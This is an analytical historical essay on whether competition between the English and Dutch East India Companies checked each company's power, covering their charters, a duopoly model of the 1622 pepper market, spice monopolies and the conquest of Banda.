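# Rivalry between the English and Dutch East India Companies as a check on company power

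## The two companies, and what it means for one to check the other

The English East India Company (EIC) and the Dutch East India Company (VOC, for Vereenigde Oostindische Compagnie) were the leading European traders in Asia in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Elizabeth I chartered the English Company on 31 December 1600. The States General, the assembly of the Dutch Republic's seven provinces, chartered the Dutch Company on 20 March 1602. Both sent ships round the Cape of Good Hope with silver and brought back pepper, cloves, nutmeg, silk and cotton cloth. They competed for almost two hundred years, sometimes on price and sometimes by force, while their home states (which had chartered them and could make law for them) fought four wars against each other. The Dutch Company ended in 1799, and the English Company went on to govern most of India.

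The history also bears on whether powerful firms in different countries today, such as the developers of the most advanced AI systems, would restrain one another. What each East India Company could do to the other depended first on its money and legal powers, which differed a good deal between the two.

### Two charters

The English Company began with a group of London merchants who agreed in September 1599 to fund a voyage, with no share smaller than £200, and petitioned the Privy Council for privileges. In their petition, recorded in the minutes on British History Online, they cited the success of a recent Dutch voyage. Their first pledges came to £30,133, which they later raised to £68,373, according to Wikipedia's *East India Company*. Elizabeth was considering peace with Spain and kept them waiting about eighteen months, according to British History Online's *Preface* to the papers.

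When the Queen signed the charter, the members gained the right to govern themselves. Every July they elected a governor and twenty-four directors, whom they called "committees". They could make by-laws that agreed with the laws of England and punish offenders with fines or prison. They had a fifteen-year monopoly, which the Queen could end at two years' notice if it brought no profit to the crown and realm, and they could send out six ships and six smaller pinnaces a year. The summary of the charter on British History Online lists no power to make treaties, build forts, keep soldiers or set up courts in Asia. The Company relied on the Queen for diplomacy, and that December its members were arranging to ask her for letters to the princes of the countries where they hoped to trade.

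In the Dutch Republic, politicians took the lead. Merchants in several Dutch ports had already formed companies, which sent at least eighty ships to Asia between 1595 and 1602 and competed with one another as well as with the Portuguese. *Competitive Collaboration* (Ruoss 2017), a dissertation on the two companies' dealings with each other, describes how Johan van Oldenbarnevelt, the leading politician of the province of Holland, and the States General pushed these ventures to merge. The merged company was a federation of six local chambers. Amsterdam put up half of the investment, Zeeland a quarter, and four smaller ports in Holland the rest. A central board, the Seventeen, set policy. Amsterdam had eight of the seats and the other chambers took turns filling the seventeenth, so Amsterdam could never outvote the rest on its own. When the board could not agree on something important, the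 States General decided.

Dutch shareholders did not elect the company's directors. The charter named the first ones (Reynders and Gerritsen 2009, *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company*). When a seat in one of the company's chambers later fell vacant, that chamber's remaining directors proposed three candidates and the provincial government chose one. Directors had to hold a substantial stake in the company, and they earned a commission of one per cent on outgoing fleets and return cargoes, which gave them a reason to favour a larger volume of trade.

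Dutch investors subscribed 6.4 million guilders, about nine times the English sum at a rough ten guilders to the pound. Any inhabitant of the provinces could invest any amount, and more than 1,100 people did so at Amsterdam alone, against 219 original members in London. The Dutch charter let investors withdraw after ten years, but Ruoss writes that the Company had a permanent capital base within that decade. The English raised a separate stock for each voyage or short run of voyages and wound it up after a few years, a practice they gave up only in the 1650s. A company that must soon return its investors' money cannot easily pay for a fort or get through several bad years. Nobody seems to have planned the Dutch advantage in full. Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker (2013), in *The Formative Years of the Modern Corporation*, attribute the Company's novel form to piecemeal repairs of a flawed design.

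The States General also granted powers that Elizabeth had not. East of the Cape, the Dutch Company's representatives could make contracts with princes in the name of the States General, build forts, appoint governors, keep armed forces and install judges. Many later accounts add the power to make war. Ruoss takes it from Pieter van Dam, the Company's lawyer in the later seventeenth century. The commentary in *The Rise of the Company-State*, part of a website on the Amboyna trial of 1623, traces the Company's sovereign rights to Article 35 of the charter. Reynders and Gerritsen's translation of the charter includes the clauses on treaties, forts and soldiers, but war comes up only in a rule for sharing out ships captured in a fight that an enemy has started. The omission made little practical difference, because the Republic was at war with Spain, whose king also ruled Portugal, and the Company's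 first fleets carried about as much in guns and ammunition as in trade goods and coin.

Each company held a legal monopoly on its own country's trade with Asia. An English merchant who broke the monopoly, known as an interloper, forfeited his ship and cargo, half to the Queen and half to the Company, and stayed in prison until he gave a £1,000 bond not to do it again. Dutch interlopers also lost their ship and cargo. Irwin (1991), in *Mercantilism as Strategic Trade Policy*, finds almost no interloping for much of the seventeenth century and treats both monopolies as enforceable. Ruoss is more doubtful about the English one, because the Stuart kings were always short of money and would license competitors when the Company balked at a loan or a gift. But neither monopoly bound foreigners. By the early 1620s the two companies together had about 80 per cent of the East India pepper trade, so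 each company's one serious competitor in pepper was a foreign firm that its own government could not ban.

The Dutch Company was closer to its state than the English Company was, more through office and family than through public money. Irwin writes that the States General helped to finance it, but the only state money in the charter is 25,000 pounds of forty groats (25,000 guilders), about 0.4 per cent of the starting capital. The Company paid this sum for its licence, and the States General then invested it in the first accounts. Governors, judges and soldiers swore loyalty to the States General as well as to the Company. The States General also ratified the appointment of governors and received written reports from returning commanders. The families who ran the trade also ran the cities and provinces. Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker (2021), in *An Admiralty for Asia*, see the Republic's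 existing public-private partnerships as a model for the arrangement.

Ruoss describes the Dutch Company as close to its government but comparatively autonomous at home, because the people who might have disciplined it were its directors' relatives and its shareholders. The English Company, founded at more of a distance from government, had to keep buying the favour of an indebted Crown, and in the two companies' early negotiations the English side was under tighter state control than the Dutch.

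### Companies that governed

Historians now often call both firms company-states. Phillips and Sharman (2020), in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, use the word for bodies that combined a sovereign's powers (waging war, conducting diplomacy, collecting taxes and trying criminals) with a corporation's profit motive and joint-stock ownership. In their account, European governments wanted to expand overseas but lacked the money and officials to do it, so rulers delegated the task. Merchants needed protection from pirates, local rulers and one another, and a company could provide it more cheaply with its own soldiers than by hiring it. The company could also use those soldiers to attack competitors. One early Dutch governor-general held that "trade without war or war without trade cannot be maintained".

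According to a review in Connections, a journal of global history, the historian Philip Stern coined the term "company-state". He argued that the English Company was a political actor from its origins, whereas older histories described a trading firm that became an empire in the eighteenth century. The charter of 1600 supports Stern's view in one respect, because it let the Company make laws for its members and imprison them, which is already a kind of government. His view fits less well in Asia, where the Company at first had no recognised right to hold forts or make treaties and gained such powers through later royal grants. For the first decades of the rivalry, then, the Dutch Company was a company-state in the full sense, while the English Company was still becoming one.

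Distance made both companies harder to govern. The round trip between Europe and Asia took about two years, so directors left much to their men in Asia. An order from Amsterdam or London to fight the rival company or leave it alone could arrive long after the events it concerned.

### The relationship in dates

Ruoss argues that the relationship between the companies changed character several times, whereas many histories describe one long race in which the weaker English slowly gain on the Dutch. In this account, the companies had little direct contact before 1650, dealt closely with each other from the 1650s to the early 1680s, and broke off these dealings soon afterwards.

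- 1602: The States General charters the Dutch Company, whose fleets go out armed against the Portuguese.
- 1605: The Dutch take Amboina, a clove-growing island in what is now eastern Indonesia, and begin to claim exclusive rights to buy spices in the region.
- 1613–15: Delegates from both sides hold two rounds of talks and settle little.
- 1617–19: The companies fight in Asia, and the Dutch seize four English ships.
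- 1619: The two governments agree a division of the spice and pepper trade, which soon fails.
- 1623: Dutch officials on Amboina execute ten Englishmen for an alleged plot; the English gradually leave the spice islands, and some twenty-five years of estrangement follow.
- 1652–54: The first war between the home states ends in an arbitration that brings the two boards back into contact.
- 1662–63: The Dutch Company besieges and takes Cochin, a Portuguese port on India's pepper coast, and claims the trade around it by right of conquest.
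- 1665–67: The home states fight a second war and make peace at Breda.
- 1672–74: They fight a third, and the companies use the peace talks to draw up common rules for the trade in Asia.
- 1682: The Dutch Company intervenes in a civil war in Banten, the Javanese pepper port where the English had their regional base; within a few years the two boards stop writing to each other.
- 1688–89: William of Orange, who already held the chief office in the Dutch Republic, becomes king of England, and the home states become allies.
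- 1757–65: The English Company's army wins control of Bengal.
- 1780–84: The home states fight a fourth war, which ruins the Dutch Company's finances.
- 1799: The Dutch Company's charter lapses; the firm is bankrupt, and its territories pass to the Dutch state.

### What counts as a check

A check on a company is anything that stops it from doing what it otherwise would, or makes that harder. A rival can check a company by selling for less, so that holding back cargoes to force up the price in Europe only loses the company customers. In Asia, it can give rulers and growers another buyer. The Dutch Company went to some trouble to obtain contracts that gave it sole rights in the main spice regions, which suggests that its officers expected competing English offers nearby to cost them money. A rival can also resist with arms, although the English Company of the 1610s was badly equipped for that,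 since it raised a new stock for every few voyages and had no right to build forts. Or its merchants can complain at home until their government puts pressure on the other government, as happened before the agreement of 1619.

A company that meets an obstacle in one place may move its trade or force to another, which is called displacement. After the mid-1620s the English Company withdrew from the spice islands and put its effort into India and the western edge of Southeast Asia, at first with less trade and lower profits. Dutch pressure had certainly stopped the English from doing what they wanted on Amboina, but it also increased the English Company's presence among the people where it settled instead.

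A company could harm its rival without checking its power. According to Irwin, English profits fell after 1615, partly because of Dutch competition. This loss to shareholders in London counts as a check on the English Company only if the Company then changed its behavior, such as by sending fewer ships or avoiding a port. The loss is not evidence of a limit on the Dutch.

We can sort such cases by comparing what a company did with what it would have done without its rival. In an imaginary port, a sultan sells pepper, and the resident Dutch merchant means to pay him six silver coins a sack. If an English merchant across the river offers eight and the Dutchman matches it, the English have checked him, because he would otherwise have paid six. If he instead sails to a smaller harbour up the coast where no Englishman lives and forces the chief there to sell at four, the sultan is rid of him at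 the chief's expense. If he burns down the English warehouse and goes on paying six, the English are poorer and the sultan gets the same price as if they had never come. If an Indian trader in the port had been ready to pay eight all along, the sultan would have got eight without the English, and they deserve no credit for it.

The rivalry could also have led a company to do more instead of checking it, if the company armed more heavily or seized a port sooner because its rival was there.

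The comparison requires an estimate of what would have happened without the rival. Sometimes a real case can stand in for this, such as a good that only one company could buy, or a port after the rival had left it. These cases are useful but can mislead a little, because the English left the places that the Dutch most wanted to hold. The test also doesn't work when applied to the whole two centuries at once. The London merchants asked for their charter because the Dutch had done well, and fear of London was among the reasons for the Dutch merger, so without either company from the beginning, the other would have taken a different form. The test works better on a single decision, where we remove only the rival and leave the Portuguese, the Asian merchants and the local rulers in place.

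## Price competition in pepper, and the spices without a rival seller

Pepper is the easiest test of whether the rivalry held down prices. Both companies sold it in bulk to the same European buyers, who had little reason to prefer English pepper to Dutch. It made up nearly 60 per cent of the Dutch Company's trade by value in 1619–21 and also dominated the English Company's early trade. The fine spices (cloves, nutmeg and mace) grew almost only on a few islands in what is now eastern Indonesia. The Dutch Company gradually took control of those islands, leaving European buyers with one main supplier. If competition between the companies held down prices, pepper should have become cheaper relative to the fine spices over the seventeenth century.

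### A model of the pepper trade in 1622

Irwin treats the pepper trade of 1622 as a contest between two firms that each decide how much to ship and then accept the European market price. The sailing seasons fit this assumption fairly well. Ships had to leave Asia within a period of less than six months to avoid the monsoon and a winter passage round the Cape, so the companies settled their cargoes at about the same time, and neither knew how many ships the other was sending. When the ships returned, the companies usually auctioned the whole cargo because investors wanted their dividends.

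Irwin took his figures from the standard histories of the two companies. Pepper sold in Europe for about £83 per thousand lb. It cost about £19 to buy in Asia and £15 to ship. He set the total cost at £35 for both companies, since the Dutch seem to have had no advantage in freight on this route. The English shipped 1.615 million lb and the Dutch 2.280 million. He had no evidence on how strongly European buyers reacted to price, so he assumed an elasticity of demand of 2, meaning that a 1 per cent rise in price cuts sales by about 2 per cent.

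These numbers determine a straight demand line, price = a − b × Q, where Q is the two companies' total shipments in millions of lb. The elasticity at any point on the line is price divided by b × Q. With a price of 83, a total of 3.895 and an elasticity of 2, b is 83 ÷ (2 × 3.895), or about 10.65, and a is 83 + (10.65 × 3.895), or 124.5. Each extra million lb lowers the price by £10.65, and demand falls to zero at £124.50.

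Irwin's three benchmark prices follow from this line and the cost of £35.

- Under perfect competition, sellers add cargoes until the price has fallen to cost, which is £35.
- If the two companies act as one firm, they choose Q to make (124.5 − 10.65Q − 35) × Q as large as possible. The best total is 89.5 ÷ 21.3, or 4.2 million lb, and the price is £79.8. This is the joint-monopoly price.
- If each company picks its own quantity and takes the other's as given, each does best by shipping (89.5 − 10.65 × the rival's quantity) ÷ 21.3. Both rules hold at once only when each ships 2.8 million lb, and the price is then £64.8. Economists call this outcome Cournot competition, after the French mathematician who first worked it out.

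| | Price (£ per thousand lb) | English shipments (million lb) | Dutch shipments (million lb) | Combined profit (£ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect competition | 35.0 | 4.205 | 4.205 | 0 |
| Independent choice of quantities | 64.8 | 2.804 | 2.804 | 167.3 |
| Joint monopoly | 79.8 | 2.103 | 2.103 | 188.2 |
| Observed in 1622 | 83.0 | 1.615 | 2.280 | 187.0 |

Irwin notes that the price observed in 1622 was higher than the price under independent choice, but it was also higher than the joint-monopoly price. On these assumptions, the two companies together shipped about 300,000 lb less than a single owner of both would have, a difference of roughly one ship's cargo, and their combined profit was within 1 per cent of the maximum possible. The exercise therefore doesn't show that rivalry lowered the price of pepper in 1622.

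It doesn't show that the companies were colluding, either. The failed market-sharing treaty of 1619 had given each company half of the pepper trade, but their shares in 1622 were 41 and 59 per cent. Two other explanations seem more likely to me. The English may have been too short of capital to ship more, whatever the Dutch did, because they were still raising money for a few voyages at a time. The true cost of pepper may also have been higher than £35. If it was £41.50, the joint-monopoly price is exactly £83 (our arithmetic). For the companies to arrive at £83 by choosing independently at the same elasticity, the cost would have to be about £62, which is hard to believe.

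### How much depends on the elasticity

The assumed elasticity matters more than anything else in the model. Irwin tests how it affects his subsidy results but not the benchmark prices, so we calculated the table below from his inputs. With his figures for price, cost and shipments, the joint-monopoly price is 59 + 41.5 ÷ e and the price under independent choice is 51 + 27.7 ÷ e, where e is the elasticity.

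| Assumed elasticity | Price under independent choice (£) | Joint-monopoly price (£) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.865 | 83.0 | 107.0 |
| 1 | 78.7 | 100.5 |
| 1.73 | 67.0 | 83.0 |
| 2 (Irwin's assumption) | 64.8 | 79.8 |
| 3 | 60.2 | 72.8 |

If the elasticity was 1, the observed price of £83 per thousand lb was £17, or about a sixth, below what a single seller would have charged, and only £4 above what two independent sellers would have charged. Rivalry would then have saved European buyers £17 on every thousand lb. If the elasticity was 1.73, the observed price equals the joint-monopoly price and rivalry saved buyers nothing. At any higher elasticity, the companies were charging more than the price that would have maximized their joint profit.

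Irwin defends a demand elasticity above 1 by arguing that firms with market power operate where demand is elastic. This holds for a single seller, who could otherwise earn more by selling less. The argument is weaker for two sellers, because a company with half of the market bears only half of the revenue lost when its extra cargo lowers the price. Two independent sellers can reach equilibrium at any market elasticity above one half. The model therefore allows an elasticity near 0.9, at which the price of 1622 looks like ordinary competition between two firms. Determining the elasticity would require a separate estimate of demand from many years of prices and cargoes.

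The model also can't show any benefit to growers in Asia, because Irwin assumes that the companies could buy as much as they wanted at a fixed price. Some evidence from the early 1620s supports this assumption, as the English Company's purchase price stayed roughly level while its shipments varied. Most of the gains from any cheaper pepper went to foreigners, because the English re-exported 80 to 90 per cent of their pepper to northern Europe and the Mediterranean. The government in London therefore had little reason to want the price down.

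### Why the Dutch shipped more

The Dutch shipped 41 per cent more pepper than the English in 1622, and from 1615 to 1625 they brought home 65 ships to the English 35. In this kind of model, two firms with the same costs and the same price should ship the same amount. Irwin attributes the difference to the 1 per cent commission that the Dutch directors earned on outgoing fleets and return cargoes.

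Suppose a Dutch chamber is considering one more ship. Filling it and bringing it home will cost £10,500, and its pepper will add £10,000 to the Company's sales. The shareholders would lose £500, while the directors would earn £100 on the sale and something on the outfitting. The directors also hold shares, so they would bear part of the loss, but a director with a modest holding would still send the ship.

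Irwin represents this by letting the directors maximise a weighted sum of profit and sales revenue. His model reproduces the quantities of 1622 with weights of 0.4 on profit and 0.6 on revenue. This means the directors behaved as if pepper that cost £35 had cost only £14.

In a market with two sellers, a company can gain by committing to ship more than would otherwise be most profitable, provided its rival believes the commitment. If the English know that the Dutch will send a large fleet whatever the price, their best reply is to send a smaller one. This helps prevent a glut and leaves the Dutch with the larger share of the market. The Dutch threat was credible because shareholders could not remove the directors, whereas English investors could make no such threat because they controlled their Company and were known to want profit. Economists call a firm in the Dutch position a Stackelberg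 leader, meaning that it commits itself first and the other firm adapts.

To estimate the gain, Irwin reruns the model with Dutch directors who care only about profit. Each company then ships 1.754 million lb and the price rises from £83 to £87.1. English profit rises from £77,500 to £91,400, and Dutch profit falls from £109,500 to £91,400, a drop of about 17 per cent. By this estimate, paying Dutch directors on turnover checked the English Company, which shipped about 139,000 lb less than it would have against a profit-seeking rival. It also made pepper less than 5 per cent cheaper in Europe.

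I would not rely much on the 17 per cent figure. Irwin chose the weight of 0.4 because it makes the model fit, rather than taking it from the directors' accounts. Anything else that led the Dutch to ship more, such as their much larger capital, would also affect that number. He concedes in a note that the weight can stand for any conduct that puts profit second.

The model also needs an assumption about how each company expected the other to react. By our arithmetic from Irwin's equations, the model fits only if both companies believed that each extra lb they shipped would lead the rival to ship about 1.8 lb more. On his scale, 0 is independent choice and 1 is perfect collusion, so he is measuring the Dutch gain in a market where both companies already restricted shipments more than a cartel would. Irwin calls the method "awkward" and "somewhat arbitrary". His judgment of the stakes also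 changed. In the abstract of a December 1990 draft, he called the gains from strategic trade policies in general probably quite small and highly sensitive to assumptions about demand, but in the published article he wrote that the Dutch gain from the charter "may have been substantial".

According to Irwin (1992), in *Strategic Trade Policy and Mercantilist Trade Rivalries*, the shareholders complained bitterly about the terms of the charter and lobbied until they got the commission provision changed. From 1647 the directors received a fixed salary. Irwin suggests that the commissions may have left shareholders worse off even while the Company earned more. This looks unlikely for the pepper of 1622 alone, since one per cent of sales and of costs comes to under £3,000, against a modelled gain of £18,000 (our arithmetic). The shareholders' wider grievance was probably better founded, since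 the directors refused to open the books, paid dividends reluctantly and spent money on aims that had little to do with profit.

Directors had less reason to send extra ships once they moved to a fixed salary in 1647, yet the Company's sales kept rising, from 78.4 million guilders in the 1640s to 84.2 million in the 1650s and 92.3 million in the 1660s, according to the accounts in Vink's encyclopedia article *The East Indies*. These totals don't refute Irwin's argument, because they cover every good the Company sold and by then it had secured much of the spice trade. But they do suggest that commission wasn't the only reason the Company shipped so much.

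Either government could have shifted the market much further in its company's favor with a subsidy, but neither tried. Irwin calculates that the best English subsidy, £83 on every thousand lb, would have raised English shipments to 3.8 million lb and cut the European price to about £65, for a net national gain of £38,500. The gain is £14,400 if the elasticity is 1 and £64,300 if it is 3, and all three figures assume that the Dutch would not have retaliated. In this model, Europe's pepper buyers save much more when a state subsidizes its company to win market share than they do from the companies' ordinary rivalry.

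### Falling prices and thinner returns

The change in prices over time is better evidence of competition than data from 1622 alone. Pepper prices in Europe fell by roughly a quarter between 1609 and 1626, while the English Company went from about one ship a year in its first decade to about four by the mid-1620s.

English returns fell too. The voyages of 1606–08 made a total profit of 234 per cent, and those of 1610 and early 1611 made more than 200 per cent. Irwin puts the average return over the first decade of the trade at about 25 per cent a year, three times the market rate of interest in London. The joint stock of 1613–20, which had to run for longer, made 87.5 per cent, or a little over 7 per cent a year, which was roughly what an English investor could have got by lending his money at home.

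This low return fits poorly with a model in which pepper costs £35 and sells for £83. If the Company made 87.5 per cent on its outlay, pepper that sold for £83 must have cost it about £44 in total (our arithmetic, which treats the joint stock's mixed cargoes as if they were pepper). At that cost and Irwin's elasticity, the joint-monopoly price is about £84 and the price under independent choice about £71. The observed price would then be just under the monopoly level. That is more plausible than a price above it, but it would mean that rivalry did very little to lower the price that year.

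Price competition caused only part of the fall in English profits, since the years of fighting between the companies must account for some of it. Pepper prices also fell for more than one reason. Shipping round the Cape cost less than the old caravan and Levant route it displaced, and a single company with the same ships would have passed on part of the saving to sell more. But it would have stopped adding ships sooner than two companies did, and nobody can say how much sooner without knowing the price elasticity of demand for pepper.

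The Dutch also worked to keep the number of sellers at two. When France chartered a company in 1604, the Dutch government refused to sell or supply ships and warned experienced Dutch sailors not to serve in it. The French company collapsed in 1609 without sending a ship to Asia. The Dutch treated a Genoese venture even more harshly in 1647. In Irwin's account, they were protecting profits that a third or fourth seller would have reduced. The English Company also benefited, though it did nothing to bring this about.

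Historians disagree about how much competition between the companies narrowed the gap between Asian and European prices over the long run. Kevin O'Rourke and Jeffrey Williamson argue that the trade stayed effectively monopolised and that huge mark-ups survived until the nineteenth century. De Vries (2010), in *The limits of globalization in the early modern world*, points out that if so, the companies should have been very profitable. The Dutch accounts don't look like those of a company with monopoly power over everything it sold. Its sales were 1.8 times its spending in the 1640s and 1.2 times in the 1690s, and they barely covered its spending in the 1750s (our arithmetic from Vink's figures). Rising costs in Asia explain part of this decline, so it doesn't measure competition alone.

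Price records from the Dutch archives support the same conclusion. *Globalization in the Early Modern Era* (de Zwart 2016) finds that the prices of many goods in the Dutch-Asian trade converged in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries because trade grew and traders and companies competed, and that they converged less where the Dutch Company controlled the market. His dissertation (de Zwart 2015) also attributes the convergence to cheaper transport. The price series behind this work has gaps, and his published dataset, *VOC Prices in the Dutch-Asian Trade, 1608-1800*, combines recorded prices with interpolated and imputed ones, so it is safer for long trends than for single years.

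### Cloves, nutmeg and mace

The Dutch Company treated fine spices as something it could own outright. *Race For Spices*, a page on the Amboyna trial website, explains that most of the world's cloves came from Amboina and the territories around it, and that the Banda islands were the richest source of nutmeg (mace is the red covering of the nutmeg seed). These places were small enough for a company with enough soldiers to hold. The Dutch conquered Banda in the early 1620s and killed or drove out almost all of its people.

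In May 1612 Hendrik Brouwer, who was drafting secret instructions for the Dutch governor-general in Asia, advised him to destroy some of Banda's nutmeg trees, which would put pressure on the islanders more cheaply than attacking their strongholds. In the 1650s the Dutch Company paid the sultan of Ternate, who claimed much of the clove country, to let it cut down clove trees outside the Amboina area. Felling trees made commercial sense only for a company that expected to be the sole seller. If the Dutch had cut down pepper vines on Sumatra, the English would have bought elsewhere and profited from the higher price.

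The Dutch took decades to complete their clove monopoly. While they tried to shut other buyers out of the Moluccas, Asian and European merchants bought cloves at soaring prices in Makassar, a port on Sulawesi whose rulers sent armed fleets to the Amboina region to get them. The Dutch closed this outlet only when they conquered Makassar in the late 1660s. Until then they faced some competition for cloves, as much from Asian traders as from the English.

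The same methods failed with pepper. Vink concludes that even with Cochin, Banten and exclusive contracts with rulers on Sumatra, the Dutch could not get a monopoly like the one they had in fine spices.

The difference shows in long-run prices. De Zwart and Flynn, in *The Significance of Early Globalization*, report price gaps between Asia and Amsterdam for sixteen goods that made up over 90 per cent of the Dutch Company's trade. Between 1600 and 1800 the gap narrowed for ten, widened for five and showed no clear trend for one. They group the goods by how much power the Company had where it bought and where it sold.

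| Goods | The Dutch Company's position in Asia | Other sellers in Europe | Price gap, 1600–1800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, Chinese and Indian textiles | One buyer among many | Yes | Narrowed quickly; almost gone by the late eighteenth century |
| Pepper | Trading privileges, but no full control of growing | Yes | Narrowed, more slowly |
| Sugar, coffee | Ruled the growers and set the purchase price | Yes | Could still narrow when European prices fell, as with sugar |
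| Nutmeg, mace, cloves, cinnamon | Controlled the supply | Few or none | Could stay very wide, as with nutmeg |

Sugar is the most useful case for judging the effect of rivalry. The Dutch Company had as much power over its sugar growers on Java as over its nutmeg growers on Banda, but European buyers could also get sugar from the Americas, and its price in Europe fell a long way. Control of the producers was therefore not enough to keep prices high, and the presence of other sellers in Europe also mattered. The sellers who mattered were mostly in the Atlantic trade, however, so the English East India Company deserves little credit for the fall.

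Prices converged fastest for tea and textiles, which had the most buyers and sellers, at up to 1 per cent a year. Pepper, which two large companies and some smaller traders dealt in for most of the seventeenth century, converged more slowly than these goods but faster than nutmeg. The theory of two-firm markets would predict roughly this pattern. We would also expect it if the number of sellers had no effect and only the Company's control over growers mattered, because among these three groups the goods with fewer sellers were also those whose growers the Company controlled more tightly.

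Other differences between pepper and nutmeg also complicate the comparison. Pepper grew along the coasts of India, Sumatra and Java, so no company could have surrounded it, even without a European rival. The English Company was in the pepper ports partly because of this geography. Buyers may also have given up one spice more readily than the other when prices rose, but nobody has measured this for 1622 or, as far as I know, for any nearby year. Because of freight, pepper sold at cost in 1622 would still have had a European price 1.8 times its Asian price (£35 against £19), so a mark-up close to 1 was never possible for pepper, though it became possible for tea.

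Fine spices were an insecure source of income despite their high prices. Together with pepper, they fell from 57 per cent of the Amsterdam chamber's sales in 1668–70 to 35 per cent in 1738–40, as textiles, tea and coffee took their place. Vink lists the Dutch Company's own price policy among the causes of its decline, because expensive spices sold less well in Asia. This weaker demand limited the Dutch regardless of what other companies did. French and English activity began to undermine the spice monopoly only after 1770.

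The Dutch raised the mark-up on nutmeg by charging a high price in Amsterdam and paying a low one on Banda, where they had replaced the islanders with planters who had to sell to them. The mark-up therefore reflects their power over growers as well as over European buyers. A second seller in Amsterdam would have lowered the selling price, but growers would have received more only if someone else had been free to land on Banda and buy.

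## Asian rulers and producers with two companies to choose from

Between 1609 and 1620, English merchants bought goods on the Banda islands, though the Dutch tried to stop them. Rulers of larger ports on Java, Sulawesi and the Indian coast could also trade with both companies for much of the seventeenth century.

Suppose the sultan of the imaginary port sells 1,000 sacks of pepper a year. The Dutch merchant offers six coins a sack under a contract that forbids sales to anyone else, and the English merchant offers eight. Signing would cost the sultan 2,000 coins a year, so he refuses. He can also raise his harbour duties, because a merchant who leaves in protest gives up the trade to his rival, and he can ask for cannon and powder as part of the price. To win the contract, the Dutch must either pay him 2,000 coins more a year or make refusal cost him more than that, by blockading or attacking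 the port.

The sultan's walls and ships make an attack more expensive, and so does an English squadron willing to fight beside him. But a contract for a good that grows almost nowhere else is worth far more to the Dutch than the 2,000 coins, because it also lets them set the price in Amsterdam, so they can afford a much larger war. An alternative buyer therefore strengthens the sultan's bargaining position but also gives the Dutch a reason to get rid of the buyer or the sultan.

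### Banda and Run, 1609–1621

*Debating Natural Law in the Banda Islands* (Van Ittersum 2016) describes seven small islands without a king. Leagues of villages competed with one another, and the orangkayas, aristocrats who had grown rich from trade, met on the island of Nera to calm disputes and negotiate sales. They were used to playing merchants from Java off against each other. The islanders had given up most of their food crops for nutmeg and lived on imported rice, so anyone who controlled the sea could starve them.

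In April 1608 the Dutch directors told their commander Pieter Verhoef to build forts in the main trading places and keep the trade there for the Company alone. They wanted this done before the Republic made peace or a truce with Spain, so the plan had little to do with the English. When Verhoef reached Nera a year later, the English commander William Keeling was already buying spices on three other islands. Keeling suggested to the harbour master that the islanders hand Banda to the King of England before the Dutch could land, but the islanders did not do so. The Dutch started building a fort, and the islanders ambushed and killed Verhoef. His successor declared war, accused Keeling of selling the islanders guns and gave him five days to leave. In August some villages signed a treaty to sell all their nutmeg and mace to the Dutch.

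The people of two small islands, Way and Run, had not signed. In 1610 another English captain convinced islanders that an English fleet would come to free them, which set off a new revolt and then a civil war. The fleet never came. In 1614 no English ship or Javanese junk got through, and the islanders probably went hungry.

The islanders of Way still bargained hard. In 1615 two English merchants slipped past the Dutch, wanting a permanent trading post and a low price. The islanders held them to Keeling's terms and told them, as they told the Javanese, "to dispatch and be gone". Dutch troops landed that May, and after driving them off, the islanders let one Englishman stay. They also sent an envoy to the English at Banten, on Java, to ask for powder, shot, cloth, rice and help in retaking the Dutch fort. In return they offered all their spices, provided the English respected their religion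 and their women.

The English sent five vessels under Samuel Castleton. In March 1616 he met nine Dutch ships off Way. Their commander, Jan Lam, was an old friend who had rescued him from a Portuguese attack at St Helena four years earlier. Castleton signed a promise that the English on the island would stay neutral, and left. Lam attacked eleven days later and took Way within a month. At least 400 islanders tried to escape by boat, and many drowned.

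That December the English Company's Nathaniel Courthope landed on Run with two ships. Leaders from Way and Run surrendered both islands to James I and promised to sell all their nutmeg and mace to his subjects. A year and a half earlier, the people of Way had refused to let English merchants settle. As the Dutch threat grew, the islanders gave up more in return for English help, and eventually they gave up the freedom to choose a buyer, which was what had made the English useful to them.

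Courthope's guns held the Dutch off for about four years. Dutch officers estimated that he had 22 or 23 cannon and 50 or 60 men, and they could spare at most 350 soldiers to attack him. But the Dutch captured one of his ships, the crew of the other surrendered, and in April 1618 the Dutch took two English vessels that were bringing rice. The English fleet that might have relieved Run went to besiege the Dutch fort at Jakarta instead. Courthope died in October 1620, when the Dutch intercepted his boat.

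The two companies were nominally allies under the treaty of 1619 when Governor-General Jan Pieterszoon Coen arrived in the Banda Islands in February 1621 with sixteen warships and nearly a thousand soldiers. The few English left on Run dared not interfere. Coen conquered Great Banda, the largest island, executed 48 orangkayas and shipped almost 800 of their relatives to Batavia (formerly Jakarta) to work as slaves. Van Ittersum estimates that about 1,000 of the 15,000 original inhabitants were left on the islands. The English kept their nominal claim to Run until the peace of Breda in 1667.

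Van Ittersum cites Adam Clulow's argument that some Bandanese groups skilfully drew the English onto their side, but she stresses how far the islanders underestimated the Dutch Company's resources and determination. The English alliance probably delayed the conquest of Run, though bad weather and tropical disease also held the Dutch up in 1618, and that June the defenders in Great Banda's mountains defeated 580 soldiers without English guns. Without the English, the islanders would almost certainly still have ended up with a single buyer, though it is impossible to say whether fewer of them would have died.

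The Dutch officers also disagreed among themselves. Laurens Reael, Coen's predecessor, told the directors that the islanders traded with the English willingly, so the Company could not claim to be defending them. He also protested against shutting out Asian merchants, who had brought the islands' food long before Europeans came.

### Makassar, 1614–1669

Makassar, on Sulawesi, was the capital of Gowa, a strong kingdom that ruled in partnership with neighbouring Tallo. According to Sutherland (2004), the Dutch had visited regularly since 1601, but Gowa's rulers distrusted them and let them trade only in season, without a permanent post. The English had a factory there from about 1614. At first it mainly supplied other posts, and by 1624 the English were bringing cloth and, increasingly, war supplies to exchange for spices, silks and dyewoods.

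Makassar grew rich on the spice trade that the Dutch were pushing out of the islands. Sutherland dates the boom from the 1620s to the early 1650s and attributes it partly to the Javanese kingdom of Mataram, which closed the ports of eastern Java after 1625. *Makassar*, a page on a website about the Dutch Company's wars, puts the Portuguese community in the town at about 2,000 people, far larger than any English presence. The ruler therefore had several buyers besides the Dutch, and the English Company was one of the smaller ones.

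Gowa's rulers wanted good prices, but they were also trying to gain direct control of the spice-growing regions. Mostert (2018) describes a diplomatic network that stretched from the Moluccas to Mecca and included the English and Danish companies and the Portuguese. The Makassarese adopted the technology these contacts brought in with remarkable ease. The Dutch were fighting a competitor for the clove trade as well as closing a market.

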